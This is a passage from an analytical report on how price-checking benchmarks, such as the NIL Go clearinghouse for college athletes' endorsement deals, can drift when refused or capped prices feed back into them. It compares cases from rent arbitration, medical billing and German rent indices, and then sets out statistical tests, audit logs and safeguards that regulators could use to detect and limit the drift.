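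The rule also depends on someone objecting. In another rent case in the Estates Gazette, a court set aside an award because the arbitrator had rejected a tenant's evidence that the landlord could have challenged but did not. In *Glenfield Motor Spares Ltd v Smith*, the High Court treated *Land Securities* as somewhat analogous when a losing party complained that the trial judge had relied on an earlier arbitrator's preference for one expert.

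### Medical bills and a baseline from 2019

US health insurers negotiate prices with the doctors and hospitals in their network. In an emergency, a doctor outside the network may treat a patient, and until recently could send them a large bill. The No Surprises Act of 2020 limits what these patients pay and leaves the insurer and the doctor to settle the rest. If they cannot agree, each makes an offer and an arbitrator must choose one.

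The arbitrator considers, among other factors, a reference payment officially called the qualifying payment amount. The Congressional Research Service's *An Analysis of No Surprises Act (NSA) Independent Dispute Resolution (IDR)* (2026) explains that this is generally the insurer's median contract rate in 2019 for the same service, in the same region and a similar specialty, raised each year in line with consumer prices. It is a frozen baseline, a benchmark fixed using data from before enforcement and then adjusted by a general index. The 2019 contracts predate both the act and the first arbitration, in 2022, so no award could have influenced them.

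Congress also barred arbitrators from considering the doctor's billed charges, which the doctor sets alone, and the rates paid by Medicare and other public programs. Arbitrators may still consider rates the same insurer and doctor agreed to in the previous four years.

Awards have risen far above the reference payment. *Supplemental Background on Federal Independent Dispute Resolution Public Use Files*, from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, reports that arbitrators decided 1,145,039 disputes from July to December 2025. Doctors and hospitals won about 85 percent of them, and the winning offer was above the reference payment in about 87 percent. Fierce Healthcare's *New CMS data spotlight continued rise in No Surprises Act disputes* puts total awards at close to $15 billion in 2025, up from nearly $4.1 billion in 2024.

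Rosso (2025) found that the gap widened fastest in two specialties. The table gives the median award as a multiple of the reference payment. Awards for emergency care, the most common type of dispute, stayed at 2.5 to 3 times the reference payment throughout 2023 and 2024.

| Specialty | Early 2023 | Early 2024 | Late 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | About 3 | Over 9 | About 13 |
| Neurology and neuromuscular procedures | Over 3 | About 12 | Nearly 17 |

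The gap could mean that the baseline is out of date or that the awards are too high. For more than 82,000 emergency disputes in 14 states, the Congressional Research Service compared both with the 2025 network rates of doctors and hospitals that had used arbitration. The median reference payment was 112 percent of the typical network rate and the median award was 312 percent, so the baseline was much closer to what insurers paid under contract. Nevada was an exception, where the reference payment was 35 percent of the network rate and the award was 118 percent, so the awards were closer.

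The study's network rates date from a year after the awards, and insurers and doctors may have renegotiated them because of the awards. If arbitration had already raised those rates, the comparison would understate how far the awards exceeded earlier market rates.

An arbitrator can award three times the baseline without thinking that price is fair, because the arbitrator must choose one of the two offers. In the emergency disputes, the median reference payment was $226 and the median award was $627. If those were the two offers in one case, an arbitrator who thought $450 was right would have to choose $627, because it is closer. High awards may also reflect which bills doctors and hospitals choose to dispute. The ten most active parties, many of them large medical groups or billing companies, brought about two-thirds of all disputes in late 2025.

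The awards cannot change the reference payment, but they can affect later awards. CMS reports that doctors often base their offers on what the insurer paid them for earlier out-of-network care, which can include arbitration awards. Doctors can also threaten to leave a network and use arbitration unless the insurer raises their contract rate. The Congressional Budget Office expected roughly 80 percent of the act's effect on the federal budget to come from changes in network prices. If a regulator later moved the baseline from 2019 to, say, 2026, the new baseline would include those effects.

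A frozen baseline keeps any errors it already contains. In *Texas Medical Association v. HHS*, decided on August 11, 2026, the Fifth Circuit struck down parts of the formula for the reference payment. The main dispute was over "ghost rates", contract prices for services that a doctor rarely or never provides. Doctors have little reason to bargain over these prices, so the prices may be low. If three doctors who perform a procedure have rates of $200, $210 and $220, and three who never perform it have rates of $90, $95 and $100, the median is $210 without the ghost rates and $150 with them. The HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff, reports that the court cited a survey in which 68 percent of primary care physicians had contracts with rates for services they provide less than twice a year.

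The Fifth Circuit upheld the exclusion of certain one-off agreements, according to Brownstone Law's *Fifth Circuit Strikes Down Parts of Federal Formula*. MedCity News (2026) reports that the old formula stays in force while federal agencies write a new one. Insurers may then have to review their 2019 contracts to determine which rates doctors actually used.

The index can also cause errors. If the baseline rose by 3 percent a year and the market by 5 percent, the baseline would be 13 percent too low after seven years. The 14-state figures show no general lag of this kind in emergency care, but Nevada's figures suggest that a national index can fit some places badly.

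### The Premier League's databank

The Premier League, the top division of English football, limits how much money its clubs may lose. An owner could evade the limit by having another company he controls overpay to sponsor the club. In December 2021, two months after a group led by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund bought Newcastle United, the clubs adopted rules requiring sponsorship deals with companies linked to a club's owner to be at fair market value. The league assesses fair market value using a databank of clubs' past deals.

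Manchester City, whose owner belongs to Abu Dhabi's ruling family and whose main sponsor is Abu Dhabi's airline Etihad, challenged the rules in 2024. In an award published that October, the arbitration tribunal accepted that the league needed some such check but found several faults in the rules. It considered it unfair that clubs could not comment on the comparable deals in the databank before the league ruled on a deal. It set aside the league's decisions on City's deals with Etihad and First Abu Dhabi Bank.

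The tribunal also objected that the rules ignored loans from owners, the avoidance channel described earlier. An interest-free loan of £100 million is worth £7 million a year to a club that would otherwise borrow at 7 percent, and an owner could offer one without any price check.

In November 2024 the clubs voted 16 to 4 to change the rules. The new version covers owners' loans, reverses some stricter wording from earlier that year, and changes how the league shares databank information with a club's advisers. Sharing it with advisers is a compromise, because the databank holds rival clubs' confidential contracts. In February 2025 the tribunal declared the earlier rules void. City had already challenged the new rules too, but settled in September 2025 and accepted that they were valid.

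The dispute was about secrecy, but the risk of feedback depends on what the databank contains. If it includes linked deals that the league has approved, earlier rulings become evidence for later ones. Limiting it to deals with independent sponsors reduces that risk, but may leave clubs with unusually valuable sponsorships few fair comparisons. Giving clubs more access also makes it easier for them to price linked deals just under the limit, because they know the comparables.

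### German rent indices count the rents they limit

German law takes almost the opposite approach. Many cities publish a *Mietspiegel*, an index of local rents by home size, age, location and quality. A landlord can raise an existing tenant's rent to the local level the index indicates, but a separate limit restricts how fast it can rise. In areas with housing shortages, a new tenant's rent generally cannot be more than 10 percent above that level.

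The German Civil Code defines the local rent level by rents that landlords and tenants agreed or changed in the past six years. It excludes homes whose rent was fixed by law or as a condition of a public subsidy. On the usual reading, rents agreed under a limit on new rents still count, because the parties agree the amount within that limit. The rent index therefore includes rents that earlier versions of the index held down.

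Suppose the local level is €10 per square meter. In the next index, half of the rents are existing tenancies at €10 and half are new contracts at the €11 limit, so the new level is €10.50. If new tenants would have paid €13 without the limit, the new level would have been €11.50. The limit slows the rise of the index, but landlords who charge the maximum still push the index up at each update.

Homes first used and let after October 1, 2014 are exempt from the cap on new rents, so their rents are partly free of the index's influence. But indices commonly group homes by age, so these rents mainly affect the figures for newer buildings and do little to correct those for older ones.

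Legislators appear to accept the feedback because they do not want the index to reflect current market rents. In 2020 they lengthened the period it covers from four years to six to slow its rise. In the terms used earlier, the index is partly a price norm. The state wants rents to follow the market slowly, and including older and capped rents helps slow them.

Berlin has also used something like a frozen baseline. The city froze most rents in 2020, and Germany's constitutional court voided the freeze in April 2021. For its 2021 rent index, the city adjusted the 2019 figures for the change in consumer prices instead of surveying rents again.

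### What each rule gives up

| Rule | Main cost | How rulings can still affect the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Utility rates based on cost | Current prices | Through the allowed return |
| Land valued without the project | Simplicity | If valuers date the project's influence too late |
| Arbitrators' awards excluded | Some recent evidence | Through rents agreed under threat of arbitration |
| Medical rates from 2019 | Fresh data | Only if the government updates the base year |
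| Premier League databank | Transparency | Through any approved linked deals it contains |
| German rent index | Independence from the limit | Directly, through capped rents |

NIL Go's exclusion of associated deals most resembles the rule that excludes arbitrators' awards. Both keep recent market prices and leave out prices that an authority decided or checked, but they still admit prices from parties who may have bargained with the authority in mind.

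English rent arbitration and NIL Go differ in who can examine the evidence. In a rent arbitration, each side can see the other's comparables and question the valuer who chose them. Hoffmann excluded the Victoria Street award partly because nobody could test the evidence behind it in the second case. The Premier League tribunal raised a similar objection because City could not respond to the databank comparables. Similarly, an athlete who cannot see which contracts NIL Go used cannot tell whether the clearinghouse wrongly included a disguised booster deal or left out a fair comparison.

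## Can a regulator detect drift from its own records?

An athlete who cannot see the comparables depends on the regulator to notice when its benchmark has drifted. The obvious figures to watch, which are the approval rate, the prediction error and the number of appeals, can all look normal while the benchmark drifts.

Once sponsors stop proposing prices above the cap, the cap could fall from $20,000 to $12,000 over several years while the checker kept approving 95 percent of deals. The benchmark's prediction error can even shrink as prices drift. In the earlier example where a $300 discount grew to $1,500, the error fell to zero as the drift reached its maximum.

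Few people appeal, because they usually lose less by accepting a lower price than by disputing it. The volleyball player would give up $4,000 by accepting the $20,000 cap, while the two Georgia athletes waited two months over deals worth less than $5,000 each. At the end of June 2026, after more than 1,800 refusals, only two NIL Go deals were in arbitration.

### Prices that pile up at a limit

When a rule treats prices on either side of a threshold differently, people move their prices to the better side. Economists call the resulting pile-up bunching. *Optimal Tax Policy with Misreporting* (Anagol, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2025) uses it to study home sales in Mumbai, where buyers pay a 5 percent tax on the price they report. The government also gives each home a guidance value, based on its location, size and a few other features. If a buyer reports less than this value, the tax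 applies to the guidance value unless the buyer wins an appeal. Thirty-five of the world's 82 largest cities use this system.

Suppose a buyer pays 10 million rupees for a home with a guidance value of 7 million. The buyer can report 7 million, hand over the other 3 million in cash and save 150,000 rupees in tax. The guidance value is the minimum value that can be taxed, so reported prices bunch at or just above it. Under a price cap, they would bunch at or just below the limit.

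Anagol and colleagues examined 260,614 sales from 2013 to 2022. Buyers reported a price within 1 percent of the guidance value in 7.3 percent of sales and more than 1 percent below it in another 13.9 percent. The bunching near the guidance value did not alone prove under-reporting, because the guidance values could have been accurate, or buyers and sellers could have started bargaining from them.

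To test these explanations, the researchers obtained separate prices from a property data firm that collects price lists from developers. These prices did not bunch at the guidance value and centered about 30 percent above it. From the gap between the two sets of prices, the researchers estimate that buyers under-reported by 11 to 30 percent. An earlier version of the study, *A Bad Bunch* (Anagol, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023), estimated 13 percent.

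The timing of the bunching provided a second test. It peaked in the days just before officials revised the guidance values, when the old values were most out of date and reporting them saved the most tax. If the values were accurate, or if people bargained from them, bunching should have peaked just after a revision. Some buyers also back-dated their sales to use the old values.

The timing evidence is stronger than the estimate of how much buyers hid. The developers' lists give asking prices for new homes, so part of the gap may be ordinary discounts, and averaging many sales would not remove that error.

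A price checker could run a similar test. Because each athlete has a different cap, it would first divide every price by the cap that applied on the day. Suppose 50 deals fall in each 5-point band from 70 to 95 percent of the cap, and 140 fall between 95 and 100 percent. About 90 of those 140 have probably moved there. If the checker kept the first price submitted for each deal, its records would show which deals the parties had cut. The records would not show which deals the parties had raised to the cap before submitting them, so the checker would need outside prices, as in Mumbai.

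The test misses deals that the parties abandoned, and a preference for round numbers can look like an effect of the cap. The test is more convincing if the pile-up moves when the cap moves. At NIL Go, a pile-up would be most worrying among unassociated deals, which aren't subject to a cap but supply the model's comparables.

### A shrinking spread

Refusals also narrow the range of recorded prices. In the earlier model of lognormal prices, the standard deviation of log prices starts at 1. If parties abandon refused deals, it falls to 0.84 after one round and 0.54 after ten. If they cut refused prices to a cap at the 90th percentile, it falls to 0.91 and stays there.

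A narrower spread is only a warning sign of drift, since chief executives' pay became much more uniform after 2007 without any price cap. The test can also miss drift completely. In the $300 example, every price falls by the same amount, so the spread does not change.

### The original model on new deals

A regulator can keep a copy of its original model and run it on new deals alongside the current one. The old model's predictions can miss new outcomes because outcomes respond to the predictions in use. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) shows that when this happens, a model trained while one predictor was in use makes extra errors after another replaces it. The extra error grows with the difference between the two predictors and with the strength of the response.

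In the $300 example, a copy trained on prices paid under the $10,000 benchmark predicts $9,700. Once the benchmark has settled at $8,500, deals also average $8,500, so the copy's prediction is $1,200 too high. Dividing that error by the $1,500 change in the benchmark gives 0.8, the weight the parties put on the benchmark.

The calculation works only if nothing else has changed. If prices had also fallen by $300 for unrelated reasons, it would give a weight of 1, which implies endless drift. Ordinary software for detecting changes in data has the same limitation. It can show that the data have changed but not whether the model caused the change (Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, 2024, *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*).

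### Breaks at each update

Market trends usually develop gradually, so a sudden change in prices just after a model update suggests that the parties are following the model. In the $300 example, the first update lowers the average price by $240. If individual prices have a standard deviation of $4,000, the regulator needs about 4,400 deals each from before and after the update for an 80 percent chance of detecting the change.

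The College Sports Commission cleared 7,639 deals in May and June 2026, enough to look for a change of that size across all sports but not in volleyball alone. If a checker keeps all its old comparables, the breaks soon become too small to detect.

Other changes can coincide with an update. In July 2026 the commission exempted more deals from the price test and widened its acceptance ranges. The Associated Press attributes much of that summer's rise in cleared deals to a streamlined process and more staff. A jump in average prices that month could have come from any of these changes.

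A regulator could separate drift it causes from outside trends by updating different sports in different months, in random order. Gower-Winter and colleagues' CheckerBoard test uses a similar idea. It splits cases into groups, gives neighboring groups opposite predictions and swaps the predictions after a set number of cases. If a type of case becomes more common whenever it gets one prediction and less common when it gets the other, the predictions are the likely cause, because an outside trend would not reverse at every swap.

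The researchers tested CheckerBoard on simulated data and on real datasets to which they had added an artificial effect. It detected strong effects reliably, and longer periods between swaps improved detection. But when there was no effect, it raised false alarms in up to 20 percent of runs, despite a statistical threshold of 1 percent. A regulator would need a lower false-alarm rate before acting on the result.

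### Deals that skip the check

Exempt deals look like a natural comparison group. The exemption for associated deals rose to $15,000 in July 2026, so deals that the model valued at around $10,000 mostly faced the price test in June and were mostly exempt afterwards. If the test had been holding their prices down, they should have risen. The regulator would have to group the deals by athlete and work rather than by price, because price is the outcome being measured. The College Sports Commission (2026) said in April that it would evaluate the effect of its first exemption.

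Enforcement can affect exempt prices too. Boosters may split a large contract into several that each fall below $15,000, which makes exempt prices look low, or move money from checked deals to exempt ones, which makes exempt prices look high. Agents carry prices from one negotiation to the next, so a cap on large deals can also hold down the prices of small ones. If enforcement lowers checked prices by $1,000 and exempt prices by $600, comparing the two shows an effect of only $400. The exemption also ends once an athlete's associated deals exceed $50,000 in a year, so the comparison group leaves out many of the best-paid athletes' deals.

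Deals with unassociated sponsors may contain disguised payments. For example, the commission's April memo described schools recruiting athletes by redirecting sponsorship money the schools used to receive into the athletes' outside deals.

### When records can reveal the effect

More data cannot always solve these problems. Suppose a model's benchmark is $100 for every thousand followers an athlete has, and prices also average $100 per thousand. Sponsors may ignore the benchmark and value a thousand followers at $100. Or they may value a thousand followers at $20 and put a weight of 0.8 on the benchmark, which adds the other $80. Both explanations fit every deal equally well.

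Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this ambiguity is general. If a fixed formula calculates each prediction from a case's features, records of the features, predictions and outcomes cannot separate the prediction's effect from the features' effect without further assumptions. They identify three situations in which the records can:

- **The predictions include some randomness.** If the checker randomly raises some benchmarks by $500 and sponsors' weight on the benchmark is 0.8, those prices rise by $400 on average. If sponsors ignore the benchmark, they do not rise.
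- **The model is more complicated than the market.** Suppose the model has by accident learned a dip in value at around 50,000 followers. If sponsors have no reason of their own to pay those athletes less, a dip in actual prices must come from the model.
- **The model sorts cases into categories.** Athletes with 49,900 and 50,100 followers may fall into tiers with different caps, although their endorsements are worth about the same. A jump in prices between them is probably an effect of the tiers.

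The second and third situations also require the effects of the features and the prediction to be additive. Without that assumption, a jump between tiers reveals the effect only for athletes near the boundary.

The researchers simulated these situations using US census data. When a fixed linear formula made the predictions, a model that used them as an input attributed the whole outcome to them, and did worse on new data than a model that ignored them. In the follower example, the same error would be to conclude that sponsors' weight on the benchmark was 1. In each of the three favorable situations, including the predictions made the model about as accurate as one trained on the new data, and even slight randomness in the predictions was enough to produce this result.

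Their proofs assume that a prediction does not change which cases appear in the data or affect anyone else's outcome. A price check changes which cases appear when it leads parties to abandon deals, and it affects other people's outcomes when agents compare deals.

### Random changes and how many deals they need

Adding randomness is the most dependable of these routes because the regulator controls it. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, proposed adding small random amounts to a model's predictions and checking whether its later predictions followed them. Because the amounts are random, any such link must come from the published predictions. They tested the method on a search engine's classifier, using historical data to which they had added feedback. The method recovered the shape of the feedback, though not perfectly.

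The test's precision depends on how large the random adjustments are compared with the ordinary variation in prices. If the checker's adjustments have a standard deviation of $500 and prices have one of $4,000, the test needs 6,400 deals to estimate the weight on the benchmark with a standard error of 0.1. If the athletes' features explain three-quarters of the variation in prices, 1,600 deals are enough. Larger adjustments would reduce the number, but *Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015) notes that they also make the published predictions worse. NIL Go would need more deals, because parties who cannot see the range respond only when an adjustment changes a decision.

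*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes an experiment to run before a model goes into use. The checker gives random yes-or-no predictions to two groups and compares how often an outcome occurs. For instance, it could tell some parties at random that their price looked high and see how many still signed. By the paper's formula, distinguishing a 40 percent signing rate from a 30 percent rate takes about 175 deals in each group, while distinguishing 31 percent from 30 takes about 16,300. At those sizes, the test succeeds only about half the time. An 80 percent chance of success takes roughly twice as many deals.

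The paper's one test on real data used an online fashion store that had placed recommended items at random positions on the page. In the men's section, position had a tiny effect on clicks, and the test detected it in only 52 percent of samples of 100,000. A regulator with a few hundred volleyball contracts could therefore miss feedback that exists.

Estimates of where a benchmark will settle must also account for errors from earlier updates, which carry over into later data, as Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) show in *Statistical Inference under Performativity*. In the $300 example, suppose each update uses 1,600 new deals, giving the average a sampling error of $100. Because each error influences the next round of prices, the benchmark's total error grows to about $167. A 95 percent confidence interval that ignored the earlier errors would contain the settled value only about 76 percent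 of the time.

Gao and colleagues correct for this by slightly changing the model in use and estimating how the data change in response. But even a correct interval would center on $8,500, where the benchmark settles, although the deals are worth $10,000.

### The minimum log

An outside auditor would need the following records to run these tests.

| Record | What the auditor could do with it |
|---|---|
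| Every price submitted for a deal, with dates, including refused and abandoned deals | See which prices the parties cut and which deals disappeared |
| The benchmark, caps and model version applied to each deal, and any random adjustment | Test for bunching, breaks at updates and responses to the benchmark |
| The athlete's features and the work promised, as they stood on the day | Compare similar deals |
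| Whether the deal faced the price test, and why not if it was exempt | Compare checked and exempt deals |
| What the checker told the parties about the range | Identify who could have responded to it |
| A working copy of each model, its list of comparables and the dates of other rule changes | Run the original model on new deals and rule out other causes |

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also stress that researchers cannot identify the effect of predictions that nobody recorded. Refused and abandoned deals help an auditor detect drift, just as unsold homes help detect sales chasing. The College Sports Commission's public totals do not include individual prices or caps, so outsiders cannot run any of these tests.

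The auditor does not need names, but each athlete and payer needs a code that stays the same across deals. Otherwise the auditor cannot spot split contracts or tell when an athlete has passed the $50,000 limit.

The log has to begin before the first decision. If the checker overwrites its models or discards withdrawn offers, nobody can recreate them later.

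## Which safeguards weaken the loop, and what do they cost?

A regulator that finds drift in its log can reset its benchmark, but the drift will start again unless the regulator also changes how it collects or uses prices. Each safeguard affects only some of the four channels (abandoned deals, deals cut to the cap, bargaining towards the cap, and hidden terms), and a few safeguards make evasion easier. Hardly anyone has tested these safeguards on a compulsory price check, so most of the evidence comes from other markets and from the simple models above.

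### Marking where each price came from

The cheapest safeguard is to mark every comparable with its history: who paid, whether the price was checked, whether the checker had refused an earlier version, and whether the parties or their agent knew the range. Without these marks, when the volleyball contract comes back at $20,000, the checker can only add it to the record, which gives an average of $16,364. If the contract is marked as repriced, the checker can leave it out, for an average of $16,000, or use the price the parties first agreed on, for an average of $16,727. If the original price later turns out to have included a gift, the checker can find the contract and remove it.

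Marks work well for repriced deals, and for abandoned ones if the checker also keeps the prices it refused. They miss influence that leaves no record, as when an agent who has seen many caps steers a new client towards one. They also depend on honest labelling, and parties at NIL Go can falsify a label by hiding a payer's tie to the school.

Clear definitions make labels harder to dispute. Under the U.S. Senate's September draft of the Protect College Sports Act, a donor is associated with a school after giving more than $50,000 over a lifetime to the school or its support organizations, including through relatives and affiliated companies. A reviewer can look up that total. A donor who gave $49,000 would be associated only if they met a vaguer test, such as having helped recruit players.

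The main drawback of using the marks is that each price the checker excludes leaves it with fewer comparables. The remaining ones may also come from payers who value endorsements differently, which was the Nebraska arbitrator's complaint.

### Letting some deals through unchecked

Some lenders approve a few applicants at random to find out whether the people they usually refuse would repay. A price checker could similarly exempt a random share of deals, but it would have to tell the parties before they agreed on a price. If it chose the exempt deals after contracts were submitted, the parties would already have set their prices expecting a check, and the checker would learn little more than it could by recording the prices it refuses.

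Even an early exemption reveals only part of the drift. In the earlier $300 example, the parties put a weight of 0.8 on the benchmark, which settles at $8,500 for deals worth $10,000. An exempt pair would drop the $300 discount but still treat the benchmark as the going rate, so they would agree on $8,800. The regulator would see a $300 gap between exempt and checked deals, although the benchmark had drifted by $1,500.

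Exempting a whole sport reveals more, because the prices people there use for comparison also recover. If the parties start each quarter from the previous quarter's average, prices rise from $8,500 to $8,800, $9,040, $9,232 and then $9,386, regaining 59 percent of their loss after a year.

Exempt deals can also return the benchmark to $10,000, provided the checker uses them alone. If they make up only 5 percent of the comparables, the benchmark settles at $8,575, which is hardly an improvement. But even when the checker uses only exempt deals, with 100 of them per update and a standard deviation of $4,000, each average has a sampling error of $400, and feedback increases the benchmark's error to about $670.

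Gifts are a bigger problem. If exempt boosters add an average of $1,000 to help the team, a benchmark built from their deals settles at $15,000, because feedback multiplies a gift by five, as it does a discount. Random exemptions therefore suit markets where few people have a reason to disguise a payment, such as ordinary home sales. For booster deals, a regulator could use an exempt group to measure drift but should keep its prices out of the comparables.

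Random selection is also harder to exploit than NIL Go's exemption for small deals, which parties can get by keeping each contract under the threshold. A booster could still submit many contracts and expect some to be selected, so the checker should randomly select athletes instead of contracts.

### Widening the range

With a wider range, fewer deals are refused, which weakens the two channels that begin with a refusal. In the earlier model where refused deals disappear, a cap at the 90th percentile falls to the original market's 35th percentile by the tenth round, while a cap at the 99th percentile falls only to the 90th, or about $36,900. The wider cap also needs far less outside data to stop falling. When a tenth of the prices in the record come from outside, the 90th-percentile cap never stops falling, but the 99th-percentile cap stops at the original 90th percentile.

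The drawback of this stability is a first cap of about $102,000 in a market where the median deal is $10,000, so a booster could hide a large gift under the cap.

Widening the range also makes the benchmark rise faster if parties aim for the top. In the earlier example, a limit 20 percent above the average let the benchmark rise 5 percent a round. A limit 50 percent above would let it rise 12.5 percent. A regulator should therefore find out whether prices are being pushed down or up before it widens the range.

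### Slowing the benchmark down

A regulator can limit how far the benchmark moves at each update. In the $300 example, a limit of 1 percent per quarter increases the time the benchmark takes to cover half the distance to $8,500 from one year to two. The benchmark still ends up in the same place, and the limit also slows its response to genuine changes in market prices. If market prices rose 10 percent a year for two years, the benchmark could rise only 8.3 percent in total and would end up about 10.5 percent too low.

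Making a large benchmark movement trigger an investigation is more useful. The regulator could compare the current benchmark with a frozen baseline and call in outside reviewers when the two differ by more than 5 percent. In the $300 example, this would happen at the second update, when the benchmark reached $9,460 and about a third of the drift had occurred. Some investigations would find only that the market had changed.

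Using older data slows the loop in a similar way. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) lets RealPage, the rent-pricing firm, train its models on competing landlords' private data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from active leases. The department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains that 12 months is the most common lease length and that only about 7 percent of leases run longer. The settlement treats data at least 16 months old as free of active leases.

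These limits are meant to stop landlords from pricing with their rivals' current information. They would not remove feedback, because year-old rents may already reflect the software's earlier recommendations. Under a 12-month rule with quarterly updates, the benchmark in the $300 example would still move toward $8,500, but it would take five years instead of one to get halfway.

The settlement also generally bars RealPage from using competitors' private data when it recommends a rent, which leaves public information and the owner's own records. This breaks a link between competitors, but a building's past rents may still reflect past recommendations, so a smaller loop can continue inside each landlord's business. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026), a settlement proposed in July with the property manager Willow Bridge, is stricter about training. It would bar Willow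 Bridge from training its own pricing software on outside private data of any age.

Reports differ on the RealPage settlement's status. MLex's May 2026 notice, *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval*, calls the approval preliminary in its summary. The difference has little practical effect, because RealPage agreed to follow the terms while it waited for the court to enter the judgment. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* reports that a group of states has argued that the federal settlement does not end their own antitrust case. Renters separately won nearly $360 million in a court-approved settlement of a private case, according to Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026).

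### Appeals that admit outside evidence

An appeal adds little if the reviewer uses the same benchmark. Suppose the benchmark has drifted to $8,500, the cap is 10 percent higher at $9,350, and the checker refuses an honest $10,000 contract. A reviewer who looks up the comparables finds that similar athletes get $8,500 and upholds the refusal. After a hundred such appeals, the regulator could cite the reviews as independent support for its model, even though they all relied on the same benchmark.

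Outside evidence can give the reviewer grounds to disagree with the benchmark. The volleyball player could show what the car dealer paid a local radio host for similar videos. The dealer has no reason to overpay the host to help a team, so the comparison could reveal a gift to the player or support an honest price. Other useful evidence includes contracts signed before enforcement began and fees for promotional work that nobody reviews.

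Parties can invent evidence too. A friend's company could write the player an offer it never meant to honor, so reviewers should give most weight to contracts that unconnected payers have paid.

Reviewers should also value the deal before they see the model's range. A reviewer who sees the range first may find reasons to agree with it, as home appraisers do when they know the contract price. Blind review takes staff time and makes the parties wait longer.

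Appeals reach few deals because parties who repriced their contract or bargained up to the cap have no refusal to appeal. A regulator can get more from each appeal by reopening similar refusals whenever outside evidence shows that the range was wrong. It should also mark any price that a reviewer allowed, for the same reason that English courts do not admit one arbitrator's rent award as evidence in another case.

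### Publishing the method and the data

Athletes need to see a benchmark to challenge it. Hong (2026), in *College sports still stacked against athletes*, notes that college sports have no central contract database like the NFL's, but college football kickers have started comparing pay in group chats. Starting kickers in the four richest conferences now average about $225,000, up about 61 percent in a year. The chats may have helped, but the article has no comparison group to separate their effect from the general rise in players' pay.

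Publishing a cap has the opposite risk, because it gives everyone a number to bargain towards, as with the payday-loan limits. Publishing averages is safer, since an athlete can't tell from an average how high a contract can go. Averages can still push prices up if everyone asks for more than the average, as when companies choose high targets for chief executives' pay.

Under the Protect College Sports Act, schools would send anonymized reports of deals to their athletic association, which would use them for a public database (Senate Commerce Committee, *Protect College Sports Act Section by Section*, 2026). Under the August changes, schools would also disclose the number, average value and total value of agreements and payments for each sports program (Senate Commerce Committee, *PCSA Revisions Summary*, 2026).

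Anonymity is hard to preserve in small programs. If a volleyball team has two deals with an average price of $12,000, a player who earns $4,000 can work out that her teammate earns $20,000. Averages also give little information about what the money bought. The Drake Group, which campaigns for college sports reform, proposes in *Appendix A* (2026) grouping the data by the service athletes provide and explicitly opening the database to the public. This would make comparisons more useful, but the smaller groups would make individuals easier to identify.

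The *College Athletics Reform Act* (Rep. Trahan's office, 2025), a rival proposal, would protect athletes' privacy by barring athletic associations, conferences and schools from requiring them to disclose the terms of their endorsement contracts. A clearinghouse could hardly check prices under that rule, since it would see only the contracts that athletes chose to disclose.

The Senate passed the Protect College Sports Act in September 2026, according to *Protect College Sports Act passes latest Senate vote* (Dial and Freemon, 2026). House leaders prepared a slightly different version in November, according to ABC News' *House to debate slightly tweaked version of Protect College Sports Act* (2026), but then decided to hold a vote on the Senate's text without amendments in the week of December 7. The House Rules Committee's *S. 4668* (2026) listed a meeting on the bill for December 9.

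Mitchell (2026) writes in *Time is running out for the Protect College Sports Act* that the House may not have enough votes to pass the bill. Saunders (2026) reports in *The Senate's PCSA Gets a House Vote Next Week* that conference officials were hearing odds of 40 to 60 percent, but puts the chance at 10 to 15 percent. Christovich (2026) explains in *Inside the First College Sports Super PAC* that the Senate has to vote again if the House amends the bill, and that the bill must reach the president before the new Congress begins in January.

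### Independent audit

An audit can force a regulator to act on what its records show, but it does not block any channel. RealPage's settlement is a useful model for auditors' access. The Justice Department selects a monitor, the court approves the choice and RealPage pays the monitor. The monitor serves three years, with a possible 18-month extension, and can interview staff and inspect the software's code and the documents on how RealPage trains its models. RealPage's general counsel must certify each year, under penalty of perjury, that the company has complied.

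The monitor's job is to check whether RealPage follows the settlement, not whether its prices are right, and the monitor's reports are largely confidential. An auditor of a price checker would need a broader task and permission to publish at least the main findings.

US bank regulators have a broader standard for model reviews. In April 2026 they replaced guidance that had shaped banks' practice since 2011 and withdrew a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends "effective challenge", meaning review by experts independent enough to be objective and influential enough to get a model changed. It also advises banks to test models they buy from vendors, even if the vendor withholds the code, and to watch for several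 models that depend on the same data. Home appraisals and the software that checks them may share data in this way.

The guidance also recommends comparing a model's outputs with real outcomes. A price benchmark that has drifted can still do well on this test, because it can still match the prices paid. An auditor needs outside prices to detect the drift.

The guidance is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, excludes generative and agentic AI, and states that failure to follow it will not by itself lead to supervisory criticism. It doesn't cover sports clearinghouses, though one could adopt its standards voluntarily.

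### Europe's rule on feedback loops

Article 15 of the EU AI Act addresses feedback loops in high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any such loops. A capped price that is fed back into a model as a comparable fits this description well.

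The duty does not apply yet. Amendments in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the chapter's first three sections, which include Article 15. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, the rules apply from August 2, 2028.

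Most price checkers would probably fall outside the rule even then. The Act lists the uses that count as high-risk, and Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* names employment, education, law enforcement, credit and insurance among the fields. The list covers models that score a person's creditworthiness but probably not those that only value a home, and it doesn't include endorsement prices. A lawyer could argue that a check on athletes' contracts affects the terms of their work, but the argument would depend on whether the athletes count as workers and the endorsements as part of their jobs. Under one of the Act's recitals, AI that tax and customs authorities use in administrative proceedings also falls outside the law-enforcement category.

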